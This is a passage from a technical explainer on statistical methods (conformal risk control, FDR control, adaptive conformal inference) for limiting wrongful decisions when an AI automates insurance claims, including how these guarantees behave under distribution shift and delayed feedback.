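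The formula also shows why the total has no limit. After R discoveries, the cut-offs can sum to at most W₀ + (α − W₀)R, which grows with R. In this example, that allows about 45 expected errors after 1,000 discoveries and about 4,500 after 100,000. LORD adds to the allowance after wrong discoveries too, because nobody yet knows which ones are wrong. The tester can also build up allowance on easy cases and use it on hard ones, so dilution works here as well.

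LORD's guarantee requires the p-values of true null hypotheses to be independent of the other p-values. Conformal p-values that share a calibration set don't meet this condition, so the insurer couldn't rely on the guarantee if it used LORD with its p-values. Bai and Jin point to work that uses e-values for online selection instead.

### Selecting AI outputs

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) was an early use of these methods on language models. It trained a small model to predict whether each answer was good enough, calculated conformal p-values, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The method was tested on trivia questions with two models that are now very old. OPT-13B got about half of the questions wrong, and at an FDR limit of 5% the method selected almost none of its answers. LLaMA-2-13B-chat got about a quarter wrong, and the method selected about half of its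 correct answers.

Gui and colleagues also tried asking the models how likely their answers were to be right, and accepting those with a stated probability of at least 95%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong exceeded the 5% limit because the models were overconfident. This approach also accepted fewer of the correct answers than their own method, for which a few hundred labelled questions were enough to work well.

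At the insurer's scale, those results would still mean a lot of harm. If LLaMA-2-13B-chat had answered a million such questions, the method would have released about 395,000 answers, nearly 20,000 of them wrong.

Gui and colleagues used the same method to select AI-written reports on chest X-rays. They counted a report as acceptable if it matched a radiologist's on at least 12 of 14 findings. A report that missed two serious conditions could therefore count as acceptable, and the FDR would not reflect the harm. The graded loss in Bai and Jin's X-ray experiment, described earlier, avoids this yes-or-no test.

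More recent methods limit the error rate among accepted answers in other ways. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes two of them. COIN uses an upper confidence limit on that error rate, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did. LEC rewrites the requirement as an average over all questions. If S is 1 for an accepted answer and W is 1 for a wrong one, and both are otherwise 0, the error rate among accepted answers is at most α when

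E[S × (W − α)] ≤ 0.

This makes calibration less conservative and dilution easy to see. At a limit of 5%, each wrong answer adds 0.95 to the sum and each correct one subtracts 0.05, so 19 correct answers offset one wrong answer.

AI systems that do research raise the same problem, since a single system can test thousands of ideas overnight. In Sargsyan's simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, 41% of the discoveries were false with a fixed cut-off of 0.05, compared with about 1% using LORD and a target of 5%. Sargsyan's software makes it impossible to run a test without updating the allowance. A separate component hides the validation data from the code that the AI writes, because no correction can make a p-value valid if the AI has already seen the data used for the test.

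Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied AI agents that look for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as a tendency to write overly long summaries. Without statistical control, 40% to 95% of the patterns the agents reported were false. The researchers then spent half the queries on finding candidate patterns and half on testing them with e-BH. This brought the FDR down to about its 10% limit, but the agents found 36% fewer true patterns on average with the same number of queries.

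Part of that loss occurs because e-BH needs the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. A team that plans for 100 but tests only 40 needs 2.5 times as much evidence for each one as if it had planned for 40. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested and restricts what the agent can see of earlier results when it chooses the next hypothesis. DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods they tested that offer the same guarantee. Limiting the share of false patterns is a sensible target for this work, because a false pattern mostly wastes the time developers spend investigating it.

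## What happens to the guarantees when the cases change

The insurer sets its threshold in December and keeps it for a year. Every guarantee so far depends on the year's claims being exchangeable with the 20,000 in the calibration set. If they aren't, the system will still divide claims between the AI and the reviewers in the same way, but the expected total may be far above 500.

### How much harm a small change can do

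The *total variation distance* d between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is also the smallest share of cases that must change to turn the old distribution into the new one. If 0.1% of the insurer's claims are of a kind that never occurred before, and the rest are distributed as before, d is 0.001.

When losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss can rise by at most d. In the worst case, every replaced claim had a loss of 0 and its replacement has a loss of 1. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove the general version, in which losses between A and B can rise by at most (B − A) × d. This is true at any threshold the insurer could have chosen from old claims, so over m new cases

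expected total ≤ m × (α + d).

For the insurer, this is 1,000,000 × (0.0005 + 0.001), or 1,500 wrongful denials. A change in one claim in a thousand can cause 1,000 wrongful denials beyond the budget of 500.

This could happen if 1,000 patients started taking a new drug in January and the AI misclassified it as an older drug that the policy excludes, when the policy actually covers the new one. The AI would deny all 1,000 claims, and if it was confident in its mistake, the risk scores would be low. The calibration set contains no such claims, so no method of choosing a threshold from it could have accounted for them. If every claim instead received a high risk score because the drug was unfamiliar, all 1,000 would go to reviewers and the total wouldn't rise.

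Small budgets are the most vulnerable to a change in the cases, because the possible increase in harm doesn't shrink with the budget. The table shows the effect of the same 0.1% shift on a million decisions.

| Harm budget | Permitted average loss | Highest expected total after the shift | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 101,000 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 11,000 | 1.1 |
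| 500 | 0.05% | 1,500 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1,010 | 101 |

Many of the experiments described earlier used limits of 5% to 10%, where a shift this small would hardly be noticeable. Good results in such experiments are therefore weak evidence that a limit of 0.05% would hold in practice.

The stricter threshold that permits only four calibration errors doesn't help much. Its expected total is 250, so it allows for a shift of only 0.025%, or 250 claims. Its 95% confidence also applies only to claims like the old ones.

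Limits on selective risk and on the false discovery rate (FDR) are just as vulnerable to a change in the cases. If the AI decides 560,000 claims, 1,000 extra errors raise its selective risk from about 0.09% to 0.27%. Selective risk can rise by up to d divided by the automated share, so the same shift can raise it more when the AI decides a smaller share of the cases. With an automated share of 5%, a shift of 0.1% could raise selective risk by two percentage points.

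Angelopoulos and colleagues published a different bound for conformal risk control (CRC). It allows each calibration case to come from a different distribution, and it adds up their distances from the new case:

expected loss ≤ α + B × (d₁ + … + dₙ),

where B is the largest possible loss. If each of the 20,000 calibration claims is at a distance of 0.001 from the new claim, the sum is 20. The bound then permits an expected loss of about 20, although no loss can exceed 1. It becomes empty once the average distance passes 1/20,000, and labelling more claims makes it worse. When all the calibration claims come from one source, the simpler bound of α + d is far tighter.

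### Reweighting the old claims

The simple bound covers every possible change, so it is often much too pessimistic about a particular one. In covariate shift, only the mix of files changes, so the insurer can reuse the old labels by counting each calibration claim in proportion to how much more common such claims have become. The *importance weight* of a file is

w = probability of such a file now / probability of such a file in the calibration data.

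Angelopoulos and colleagues adapt CRC by choosing the least cautious setting, λ, at which

[w₁L₁(λ) + … + wₙLₙ(λ) + wB] / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w) ≤ α.

Here w is the weight of the new case, so the threshold can differ between cases. If the weights are correct, the original guarantee holds again.

After the insurer took over the plan for retired people, hip operations rose from 10% to 20% of claims. A hip claim now has a weight of 0.20/0.10, or 2, and any other claim has a weight of 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. The calibration set contains 2,000 hip claims and 18,000 others, so the weights add up to 20,000.

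Suppose the lowest-scoring wrongful denials in the calibration set alternate between hip claims and others, starting with a hip claim. Their weights add up as follows:

| Wrongful denials below the threshold | Sum of weights |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 8.7 |
| 7 | 10.7 |

For a new hip claim, the sum can be at most 0.0005 × 20,002 − 2, or about 8.0, so the insurer can permit five errors. For any other claim, the sum can be at most about 9.1, so the insurer can permit six. Without weights, the insurer would have permitted nine. The expected total of wrongful denials would then have been about 720, because those for hip claims would have doubled from 250 to 500, while those for other claims would have fallen from 250 to about 220.

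The total variation distance in this example is 0.1, so the simple bound allows 100,500 wrongful denials. The actual increase without weights is about 220. The new drug has a distance of only 0.001 but could add 1,000 wrongful denials. The distance measures how different the new claims are, which can be a poor guide to how much harm will result.

In practice the insurer has to estimate the weights. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that it can do so without labels, by training a program to tell new files from old ones. If the program is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a file a two-thirds chance of being new, the file's weight is (2/3)/(1/3), or 2. But an insurer that sets its threshold in December has no files from the new year, so it must either forecast the mix of claims, which may be possible before a planned takeover, or wait until some have arrived.

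Large weights cause a different problem. Suppose one type of claim rises from 1% to 20% of all claims, giving it a weight of 20. A single low-scoring error of that type in the calibration set would count as 20 errors, twice the insurer's allowance of about ten. All new claims of that type would go to people, because even with no calibration errors the formula gives 20/20,020, or about 0.1%, which is twice the limit. With 20,000 labels and a limit of 0.05%, the insurer can't automate any claim with a weight above about ten.

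A common summary of this cost is the *effective sample size*,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the hip example, the effective sample size after reweighting is 18,000, so the insurer loses little precision. When one type of case rises from 1% to 20% of the total, the effective sample size falls to about 4,300, which means the 20,000 labels are roughly as informative as 4,300 labels from the new mix would be.

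Weights on claims that the AI never decides may not matter, though. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, simulated 640 cases of covariate shift and calculated how many labels one method needed in each. The number of labels had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a measure based on the weights of automated cases alone, but only 0.03 with the effective sample size of the whole set. This result comes from one family of simulations, but it suggests that an insurer can ignore the large weights on the fast-growing type of claim if it sends every claim of that type to people.

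### When the correct answers change

Prevalence shift can leave the insurer's total number of wrongful denials almost unchanged. Suppose 900,000 of its claims are valid and 100,000 are not, and a campaign against fraud removes half of the invalid ones. The valid claims stay the same, so the AI still wrongly denies about 500 of them. But if the number of invalid claims it denies on its own falls from 50,000 to 25,000, the share of its denials that are wrong rises from about 1% to about 2%. A limit on the FDR among denials would then fail, although no more people suffer harm.

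The total can change much more when few people are at risk. If a disease becomes twice as common among patients, a program that misses a fixed fraction of the sick will miss twice as many. A deployer that knows the new proportions can correct for this by multiplying each loss by a weight that depends on the label. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that CRC then works as usual if the weights are known and bounded. The largest possible loss rises to the old maximum times the largest weight, so the deployer needs more labels.

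Reweighting doesn't help with concept shift, because the old labels are wrong. If the new physiotherapy rule affects 2,000 claims a year and the AI keeps denying them all without review, that adds 2,000 wrongful denials a year, four times the budget. An insurer that knows about the rule can relabel the affected calibration claims, but it can't do this for a change that nobody announced, such as clinics starting to use an old billing code for a different treatment.

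### Weighted conformal selection

Conformal p-values, which the FDR methods use, can also take importance weights. The weighted p-value for a new claim is

p = (w + sum of the weights of calibration errors with a risk score at or below the new claim's) / (w + sum of all the calibration weights).

In an earlier example, five calibration errors had lower scores than the new claim, and the p-value was about 0.0003. If the new claim and three of those errors concern hip operations, the weighted p-value is (2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 0.89)/20,002, or about 0.0005. The claim looks riskier because the AI's errors on hip operations now carry more weight.

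The proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure relies on conformal p-values being too high or too low together. With weights, this proof no longer works because each new claim's p-value includes its own weight w. E-values avoid this problem because the e-BH procedure needs no assumption about dependence. Liu and colleagues note that Bai and Jin's weighted e-values limit the average loss among automated cases under covariate shift, and that Bai and Jin also analyse what happens when the weights are estimated.

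### Giving recent claims more weight

Often a deployer suspects that its cases are drifting but can't say how. Farinhas and colleagues developed *non-exchangeable conformal risk control* for this situation. The deployer fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, based on its expected relevance, and then runs CRC on the weighted losses. In a drifting series, recent cases get higher weights.

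This method doesn't remove the effect of the shift. It adds a term to the guarantee:

expected loss ≤ α + (B − A) × Σ w̃ᵢ × dᵢ.

Each w̃ᵢ is the weight of case i divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. Each dᵢ is the total variation distance between the original sequence of cases and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping changes nothing, so every dᵢ is zero and the ordinary guarantee returns. With equal weights, the added term is roughly an average of the distances, so unlike the published CRC bound, it doesn't grow with the size of the calibration set.

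The added term is smallest if every calibration case has a weight of zero, but then the deployer ignores all its data and can't automate anything. So Farinhas and colleagues look for weights that keep the term small while remaining spread over many cases. If the distance grows steadily with a case's age, their solution is to multiply the weight by a constant slightly below 1 for each step back in time.

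Some of their experiments used a constant of 0.99. The weights then add up to at most 99, but the insurer's rule requires a total of at least 1,999, so the insurer could not automate any claims. It would need a constant slightly above 0.9995, and the weighted average of how far back its past claims lie would then be about 2,000 places.

Suppose the distance between two claims grows by one millionth for each place between them. For independent claims, dᵢ is at most twice that distance. The guarantee for the next claim then corresponds to an expected total of about 20,500 per million with equal weights and about 4,500 with decaying weights. The second figure is much lower but still nine times the budget, and it applies only to the next claim. If the insurer keeps the same threshold until December, the distances keep growing, which is one reason to recalibrate as new labels arrive.

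The larger obstacle is that the deployer usually doesn't know the distances, as Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge. The method can still produce a better threshold than ordinary CRC, but an insurer that can't quantify the added term can't convert the result into a harm budget.

### Planning for the worst case

A deployer can instead choose a set of possible changes and require the limit to hold for all of them. If the set contains every shift up to a distance d, the insurer must run CRC with α − d in place of α. With a limit of 0.0005, it must stop automating once d reaches 0.0005, which corresponds to a change in 500 claims in a million.

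The insurer gives up less if it can assume a limit on how much more common any kind of claim becomes, where a "kind" is a file together with its correct decision. If no kind becomes more than twice as common, the expected loss can at most double, so running CRC with α/2 keeps the expected total within 500 under any such shift. This gives the same threshold as the earlier rule for 95% confidence, which permits four calibration errors.

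This protects against the doubling of hip operations without the insurer having to predict it. But it doesn't protect against the new drug or the new physiotherapy rule, because they produce claims that never occurred before, and an increase from zero is infinite in relative terms. Many of the changes that should worry an insurer most produce new kinds of claims.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe another version of CRC for changes to individual files. The deployer lists possible alterations, runs the system on every altered version of each calibration case, and records the largest loss for each case. The insurer could test what its AI does when a referral letter is missing, a scan is faint or a hospital uses a different form. If any version of a valid claim leads to an automatic denial, that claim counts as an error. CRC then limits the expected value of this largest loss. The deployer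 doesn't need to know how likely each alteration is, but the guarantee doesn't cover alterations missing from the list.

### Experiments on corrupted images

All these repairs adjust the threshold for a given risk score. A shift in the cases can also damage the score itself, so that it no longer distinguishes the AI's errors from its correct decisions.

Rabanser and Papernot measure this damage with the *selective-classification gap*, the difference between the accuracy a perfect ranking would give at a given automated share and the program's actual accuracy. If a program is right about a fraction a of all cases, a perfect ranking gives an accuracy of 1 for automated shares up to a, and of a/c for any larger share c. They tested classifiers on CIFAR-10C, small photographs with artificial corruptions of increasing severity, and on Camelyon17, tissue images from several hospitals. The gap widened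 as the images moved further from the training data. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis that includes the same experiments, Rabanser explains that the gap widens because declining uncertain cases no longer isolates the easy ones.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on four datasets for classifying satellite and aerial images. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity, then measured how much accuracy improved when each model declined to classify the 10% of images it was least confident about. The improvement fell to zero as severity rose, and for a few models it became slightly negative.

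Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right about only 15% of images, declining to classify a tenth of them can raise its accuracy to at most 16.7%, however good the ranking is. Lehmann and colleagues also report the gap averaged over all possible shares of automated images, which doesn't depend on the choice of 10%. A perfect ranking scores 0 on this average, and a random one scores about −a × ln a, where a is the model's accuracy on all images and ln is the natural logarithm.

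| Images | Accuracy | Largest possible gain from declining 10% | Average gap | Average gap of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | about 0.15 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | about 0.37 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | about 0.28 |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 47% | 5.2 points | 0.148 | about 0.35 |

The models' confidence therefore became much less informative, though it was still better than chance. Declining 10% of cases was far too little when most answers were wrong. Lehmann and colleagues fixed the share of images declined, so a system with a fixed confidence threshold might have declined more. But it would still have given limited protection, because the models were badly overconfident. Under level 3 cloud, the confidence of the models trained on satellite or aerial images was off by an average of 40 percentage points,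 and it was almost always too high.

For an average of 9.9% of the test images, the corruption moved the image a long way in the model's internal representation, and the model gave a wrong answer with over 90% confidence. In the insurer's system, such cases would get low risk scores and go through without review. The share was 14% for models trained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for models trained on ordinary photographs, so specialised training did not protect against this failure.

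Rescaling the confidence on clean images, a common remedy, left the 40-point error unchanged. Another common remedy, replacing the final layer with one that models its own uncertainty, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. A deployer also could not have picked a safe model from tests on clean images, because the models' ranking by quality of confidence on those images had almost no relation to their ranking under level 3 cloud.

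Scores based on more than the model's confidence may work better when the cases change. Heng and Soh tested their score, which compares each case with past correct decisions and past errors, on image and language tasks under covariate shift. It consistently outperformed existing scores, and simply adding it to a confidence-based score combined the strengths of both. A better score would let the insurer automate more at a given budget, but the guarantee would still depend on the calibration claims resembling the new ones.

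### A correction that released patients who died

The lung cancer study by Li and colleagues, discussed earlier, shows how correcting for prevalence shift can do harm. They took models trained on one group of patients and applied them to another in which a smaller share died within two years (28 of 123). To correct for this, they shifted all of a model's risk estimates by the same amount on a logarithmic scale, until the average matched the death rate in a sample of 31 patients. They then used conformal prediction with a 90% target to decide which patients the system could release without human review.

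For the model based on clinical records, the results before and after the correction were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sent to human review | 100% | 42.5% |
| Prediction sets that contain the true outcome | 91.7% | 91.0% |
| Patients who died that the system released | 0% | 39% |

In the worst 5% of random divisions of the data, the system released at least 77% of the patients who died. A hospital that looked only at the first two rows would have missed this and thought the correction had worked.

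The guarantee held here. Li and colleagues calibrated the threshold on patients from the new group, and the 90% target applied to all patients together. About 77% survived, so their scores largely determined the threshold. If a fraction π of patients die and the sets may miss the true outcome in a fraction α of cases, the guarantee requires the sets to include death for only a fraction 1 − α/π of those who die, which is 56% when π = 0.228 and α = 0.1.

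A harm budget could have allowed the same result. The patients who died were 22.8% of the total, and releasing 39% of them amounts to 8.9% of all patients, which is within a limit of 10% per patient. Out of 1,000 patients, about 89 would be released and die within two years. That limit is too loose when only 228 of the 1,000 would die, and a deployer can discover this before deployment by converting the limit into a number of people.

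The correction made almost no difference to a second model, based on features of medical scans. With or without it, the model released about 41% of the patients who died. With the same model, a method designed for prevalence shift sent only 8% of patients to review and released 84.5% of those who died. That method assumes that patients with the same outcome look alike in both groups, which may not have been true. There were 28 deaths in total, so these percentages are imprecise, but they are large enough to show that a prevalence correction needs a separate check on the people it could harm.

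### Refusing to give a guarantee

A method can also respond to a shift by offering no guarantee. Liu and colleagues' method is for a deployer that wants to guarantee, under covariate shift, both that the AI will answer at least a certain share of the new cases and that at most a certain fraction of its answers will be wrong. The method uses labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones. It divides the cases into groups chosen in advance, estimates how much more or less common each group has become, and allows for the error in those estimates. If no threshold passes the tests for both guarantees, the method offers neither.

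They tested several methods in 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 repetitions of each.

| Method | Settings in which it gave a guarantee | Settings with significantly too many violations |
|---|---|---|
| True weights known | 583 | 0 |
| Weights estimated, with an allowance for error | 8 | 0 |
| Estimates taken at face value | 1,024 | 662 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Worst case over all permitted shifts | 0 | 0 |

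The result for weighted conformal prediction is consistent with the method's theory, which limits a different quantity, the average over all cases. But it shows that a deployer must check which quantity a guarantee covers.

Caution about the weights greatly increased the number of cases needed. In one setting, the method with known weights always gave a guarantee once it had 16,384 cases, while the method with estimated weights needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many. Other differences between the two methods may account for some of that factor. Having more groups also made a guarantee harder to obtain. With about a million cases, the method with estimated weights always gave a guarantee with 4 groups, did so 72% of the time with 8, and never did with 16.

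More data can't solve the problem if the deployer knows only that no weight exceeds some maximum. Liu and colleagues prove that in this setting, for any number of cases, there is a situation where a guarantee is possible but every method that is valid in all situations must refuse at least half the time. The deployer has to assume something more about the shift, such as that nothing changes within each group on a given list.

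That assumption can be wrong without any sign. In a simulation designed to break the method, the cases the AI tended to get wrong became more common within each group, and the method gave false guarantees. The insurer would face this problem if it treated hip operations as one group and repeat operations, which its AI handles badly, became a larger share of that group.

Liu and colleagues also tested a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories. The AI had to answer at least 60% of the questions, with at most 10% of its answers wrong. They ran the procedure 1,000 times on each of two language models, the older Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The cautious method never gave a guarantee. The method that treated its estimates as correct gave one for Llama in 99.9% of the runs, but 27.8% of the answers were then wrong, nearly three times the limit.

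Refusal seems to have been the right response. Liu and colleagues later checked the answers and estimated that Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions within the 10% limit, and DeepSeek about 21%. No threshold could have met the deployer's target, so the deployer would have needed a better model or a lower target.

### Which guarantees survive, and which failures are visible

The table compares the methods for a threshold that stays fixed all year. "Holds" means the original limit still applies to the expected value.

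| Method | Covariate shift | Prevalence shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on selective risk | Fails if files that the AI gets wrong become more common | Can fail, especially if the harmed group is small | Fails if the AI decides the affected cases alone |
| CRC | Fails in the same way; the total rises by at most d × m | Total changes with the number of people at risk | Fails by up to the number of affected cases |
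| FDR limit | Fails in the same way | Can fail even if the total stays the same | Fails in the same way as CRC |
| CRC or e-values with importance weights | Holds if the weights are correct | Holds only if the weights depend correctly on the label | Fails until someone relabels the old cases |
| Non-exchangeable CRC | Holds with an added term, usually unknown | Same | Same |
| CRC with α divided by the largest permitted increase | Holds if no kind of case grows by more than that | Same | Fails, because the affected cases are new |
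| CRC on a list of altered files | Holds only for the listed alterations | Not covered | Not covered |
| Is the change visible without new labels? | Often, in the mix of files | Sometimes, in the share of proposed denials | Usually not |

Covariate shift is the easiest change to notice. After the takeover, the insurer can count the hip operations, and its automated share may also change. But an unchanged automated share is weak evidence that the AI is still accurate, because an AI that is confidently wrong about claims for a new drug will still decide them automatically. After the change in the physiotherapy rule, the files, the risk scores and the automated share could all look the same as they did in December while the AI wrongly denied 2,000 more people. The insurer would find out only when patients appealed or when someone checked a sample of the decisions against the new policy.

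## Adjusting or stopping automation as errors are discovered

An insurer that can't predict how its claims will change can still respond to errors as it discovers them. The simplest way is to count the AI's wrongful denials from 1 January and send every claim to a person once the count reaches 500.

### Stopping at 500

If the insurer learns of each error before the AI decides the next claim, the actual number of errors can't exceed 500. This limit holds every year, not just on average, even with new drugs, new rules, poor risk scores or deliberate manipulation. It requires no calibration set and no assumptions about the claims. The rule resembles alpha-spending, except that the insurer counts actual errors against its allowance instead of expected ones. If errors vary in severity, with each loss at most 1, the insurer must stop once the total loss passes 499, because the next loss could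 take the total above 500.

Stopping the AI at 500 errors reduces the number of claims it can decide. If the AI decided every claim, it would reach 500 errors after about 50,000 claims, in the third week of January. With the threshold from conformal risk control (CRC), it would reach 500 around the end of an ordinary year. But if the new drug described earlier added 1,000 errors, spread evenly over the year, the count would reach 500 at the end of April. With a score that has an AUROC of 0.9, reviewers would then have to take over about 373,000 claims that the AI would otherwise have decided. At 15 minutes a claim, this would require 93 extra reviewers for the rest of the year.

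Like any cap on the AI alone, stopping does more harm than good if reviewers make more mistakes than the AI. At an error rate of 2%, they would wrongly deny about 7,500 of those 373,000 claims, compared with about 1,000 for the AI. If error reports show a few wrongful denials of the same drug, the insurer can do better by sending all claims for that drug to reviewers and leaving the rest automated. The AI can keep proposing decisions on claims for that drug without affecting patients, and the insurer can compare the AI's proposals with the reviewers' decisions to see when the fault is fixed.

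### What delay costs

Suppose the insurer learns whether a decision was right only after 30 days. It receives about 2,740 claims a day, so at any time it is waiting to learn whether about 82,000 decisions were right. If the AI made all of them with an error rate of 1%, about 820 would be undiscovered errors. If the insurer stopped the AI after discovering 500 errors, the total would be about 1,320.

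The number of unseen errors depends on how fast the AI is making them:

| Situation | Wrongful denials at a yearly rate | Made in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| CRC threshold in an ordinary year | 500 | 41 |
| The new drug alone | 1,000 | 82 |
| AI decides every claim | 10,000 | 820 |
| Wrong exclusion in the policy table | 200,000 | 16,400 |

The insurer can restore the guarantee by treating every outstanding automated claim as an error until it learns otherwise. The known errors and outstanding automated claims must then always total no more than 500. But this lets the AI decide only about 17 claims a day, or 6,000 a year.

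A less drastic rule requires the insurer to assume a maximum error rate for outstanding claims. With 560,000 automated claims a year, about 46,000 are outstanding. If the insurer assumes that at most 0.3% of these are wrong, about three times the usual rate, it must allow for 138 unseen errors and pause at 362 known ones. It can resume if fewer of the outstanding claims turn out to be wrong than it assumed. The wrong exclusion in the policy table would violate this assumption on its first day.

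Faster checking is a better remedy. With a one-day delay, only about 2,700 claims are outstanding, and at an error rate of 1% they contain 27 unseen errors. Some faults can be detected without labels. The wrong exclusion would triple denials from about 270 a day to about 820, so an insurer that pauses automation whenever denials jump could catch it within a day.

### Adaptive conformal inference

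*Adaptive conformal inference* is a gentler rule, which tightens the threshold after each error instead of stopping altogether. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for prediction sets, to keep the fraction of sets that miss the right answer near a target. For the insurer, the rule after each claim is

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (α − loss).

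As before, α is 0.0005 and a claim that goes to a person has a loss of zero. The new quantity, γ, sets the size of the adjustments. Suppose the insurer replaces each risk score with its rank among the calibration claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a threshold of 0.5 automates about half of all claims. With γ at 0.01, every claim without an automated error raises the threshold by 0.000005, and every wrongful denial lowers it by almost 0.01. One wrongful denial therefore reduces the share of claims the AI decides by about one percentage point, and it takes 1,999 claims without an error to reverse the drop.

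The limit on the total follows from adding up the adjustments:

1. Let q₁ be the starting threshold and q′ the threshold after T claims. The thresholds in between cancel out (mathematicians call this telescoping), which leaves q′ = q₁ + γ × (αT − total loss).
2. Rearranging gives total loss = αT + (q₁ − q′)/γ.
3. The threshold always stays above −γ. Below zero the AI decides nothing, so the loss is zero and the threshold rises. A fall can start only from zero or above, and each fall is smaller than γ.
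4. The total loss is therefore less than αT + q₁/γ + 1.

With a million claims and a starting threshold of 0.5, the limit is 500 + 50 + 1, or 551. It applies to the actual total for any set of claims, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the threshold. An insurer that needs a limit of 500 can set α to 0.000449. Raising γ to 0.1 instead would reduce the limit only to 506, and each error would then remove ten percentage points of automation.

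The rule also makes the total much more predictable. In an ordinary year, with an AUROC of 0.9, the threshold would settle near 0.56 and vary by about 0.03. Step 2 then gives a total of about 494, with a standard deviation of about 3, compared with about 160 for a fixed CRC threshold. The total varies less because a threshold that is too high produces extra errors, which then lower the threshold.

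But the limit doesn't guarantee how much work the AI keeps. Suppose the claims for the new drug have low risk scores that rank around 0.1. They alone cause twice the permitted error rate, so the threshold must fall to about 0.1 before the errors stop. The AI's share drops from 56% to about 10% because of one drug. A person reading the error reports can separate that drug's claims from the safer claims around them, which a single threshold can't do.

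Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, prove that some loss of automation is unavoidable when a system must learn while an opponent inserts unusual cases. Over T cases, they count the system's errors and the ordinary cases it needlessly refers instead of deciding. For one simple family of problems and any a between 0 and 1, every method faces some sequence of cases that causes at least Tᵃ/32 expected errors or at least T¹⁻ᵃ/2 needless referrals. Over a million cases, a method that always keeps its expected errors below 1 can be forced into about 15,600 needless referrals. If the limit is 500 expected errors, that number falls to about 31. These figures are minimums, and the general-purpose method they propose can need far more referrals.

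Gibbs and Candès tested their rule on forecasts of stock market volatility, where 10% of the forecast ranges were supposed to miss. A fixed setting missed far more than 10% of the time during some periods, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive rule's miss rate stayed close to 10% over periods of about two years. They examined 12 stocks and displayed four on which the fixed setting clearly failed, but the adaptive rule did well on all 12. The insurer's problem is harder because a forecaster with a 10% target sees a miss about every tenth day, while the insurer should see only one error in 2,000 claims.

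### Feedback that arrives late or never

The limit of 551 works only if the insurer learns the outcome of every claim the AI decides. Suppose it learns of only one wrongful denial in ten because the other patients don't appeal. The rule will keep the known errors near 500 while the true total approaches 5,000. Stopping at 500 known errors fails in the same way, so the insurer has to look for the errors nobody reports.

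*Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) works out how delay affects the limit for the adaptive rule. If the longest delay is d cases and scores lie between 0 and 1, the expected total can exceed αT by at most 1/γ + d + 1. With a delay of 82,000 claims, the insurer's limit rises to about 82,600. This is far too pessimistic for most years because it allows for the AI being wrong about every outstanding claim, but no smaller limit would cover a fault that makes the AI wrong about everything.

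How the insurer applies late outcomes also matters. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study a version in which each outcome adjusts the threshold in use when the AI made that prediction. They show that this amounts to running many separate rules in turn. With a delay of five cases, cases 1, 6 and 11 share one threshold, and cases 2, 7 and 12 share another. The insurer would have about 82,000 thresholds, each adjusted about 12 times a year. Each would also have its own starting allowance for errors, so the combined limit on errors would be larger than the number of claims. One running threshold, as in Wang and Simeone's analysis, is much safer.

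El Halabi and Brandt also compare the delay with how long a pattern in the errors lasts. The ratio of the two explained the rule's performance well in simulations where errors faded steadily, but less well for other patterns. For an insurer with a 30-day delay, a two-week epidemic would be over before the threshold changed. Reviewers would receive extra claims in the following weeks, when the AI was accurate again.

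Late labels can also mislead. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that if the delay is unrelated to the outcome, a running test of the error rate stays valid and only takes longer to detect a problem. Insurance probably violates that condition. The insurer may confirm a correct denial within days but discover a wrongful one only after a long appeal, so the most recent months will look safer than they were.

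### Tests on language models

Kotte tested an adaptive rule on language models that extract names from text and answer questions. When the data shifted gradually, fixed thresholds exceeded the permitted error rate in 15 of 25 settings, while the adaptive rule exceeded it in only one. Kotte then calibrated both methods on one dataset and tested them on another, with a permitted error rate of 10%. Both methods exceeded that rate in 14 of the 16 transfers.

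The adaptive rule that Kotte describes appears to have the wrong sign. The system answers when its reliability score is at or above the threshold, so a higher threshold is more cautious. But the printed formula lowers the threshold after a loss, which makes the system answer more often. When the system declines a case, the formula raises the threshold, which makes it decline more often.

The results fit this mistake. In half of the 16 transfers, the adaptive system declined at most 10% of cases, although its average loss on the cases it answered was between 43% and 73%. In two others, it declined everything. A correct rule would have declined far more cases after so many losses, so the 14 failures aren't a fair test of adaptive conformal inference. If the same formula produced the good result under gradual shift, that result is doubtful too, because a system that stops answering can't exceed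 a limit.

Adaptive conformal inference limits only the loss per case received, whereas Kotte's standard is the error rate among the answers given, so even a correct rule might have failed by that standard.

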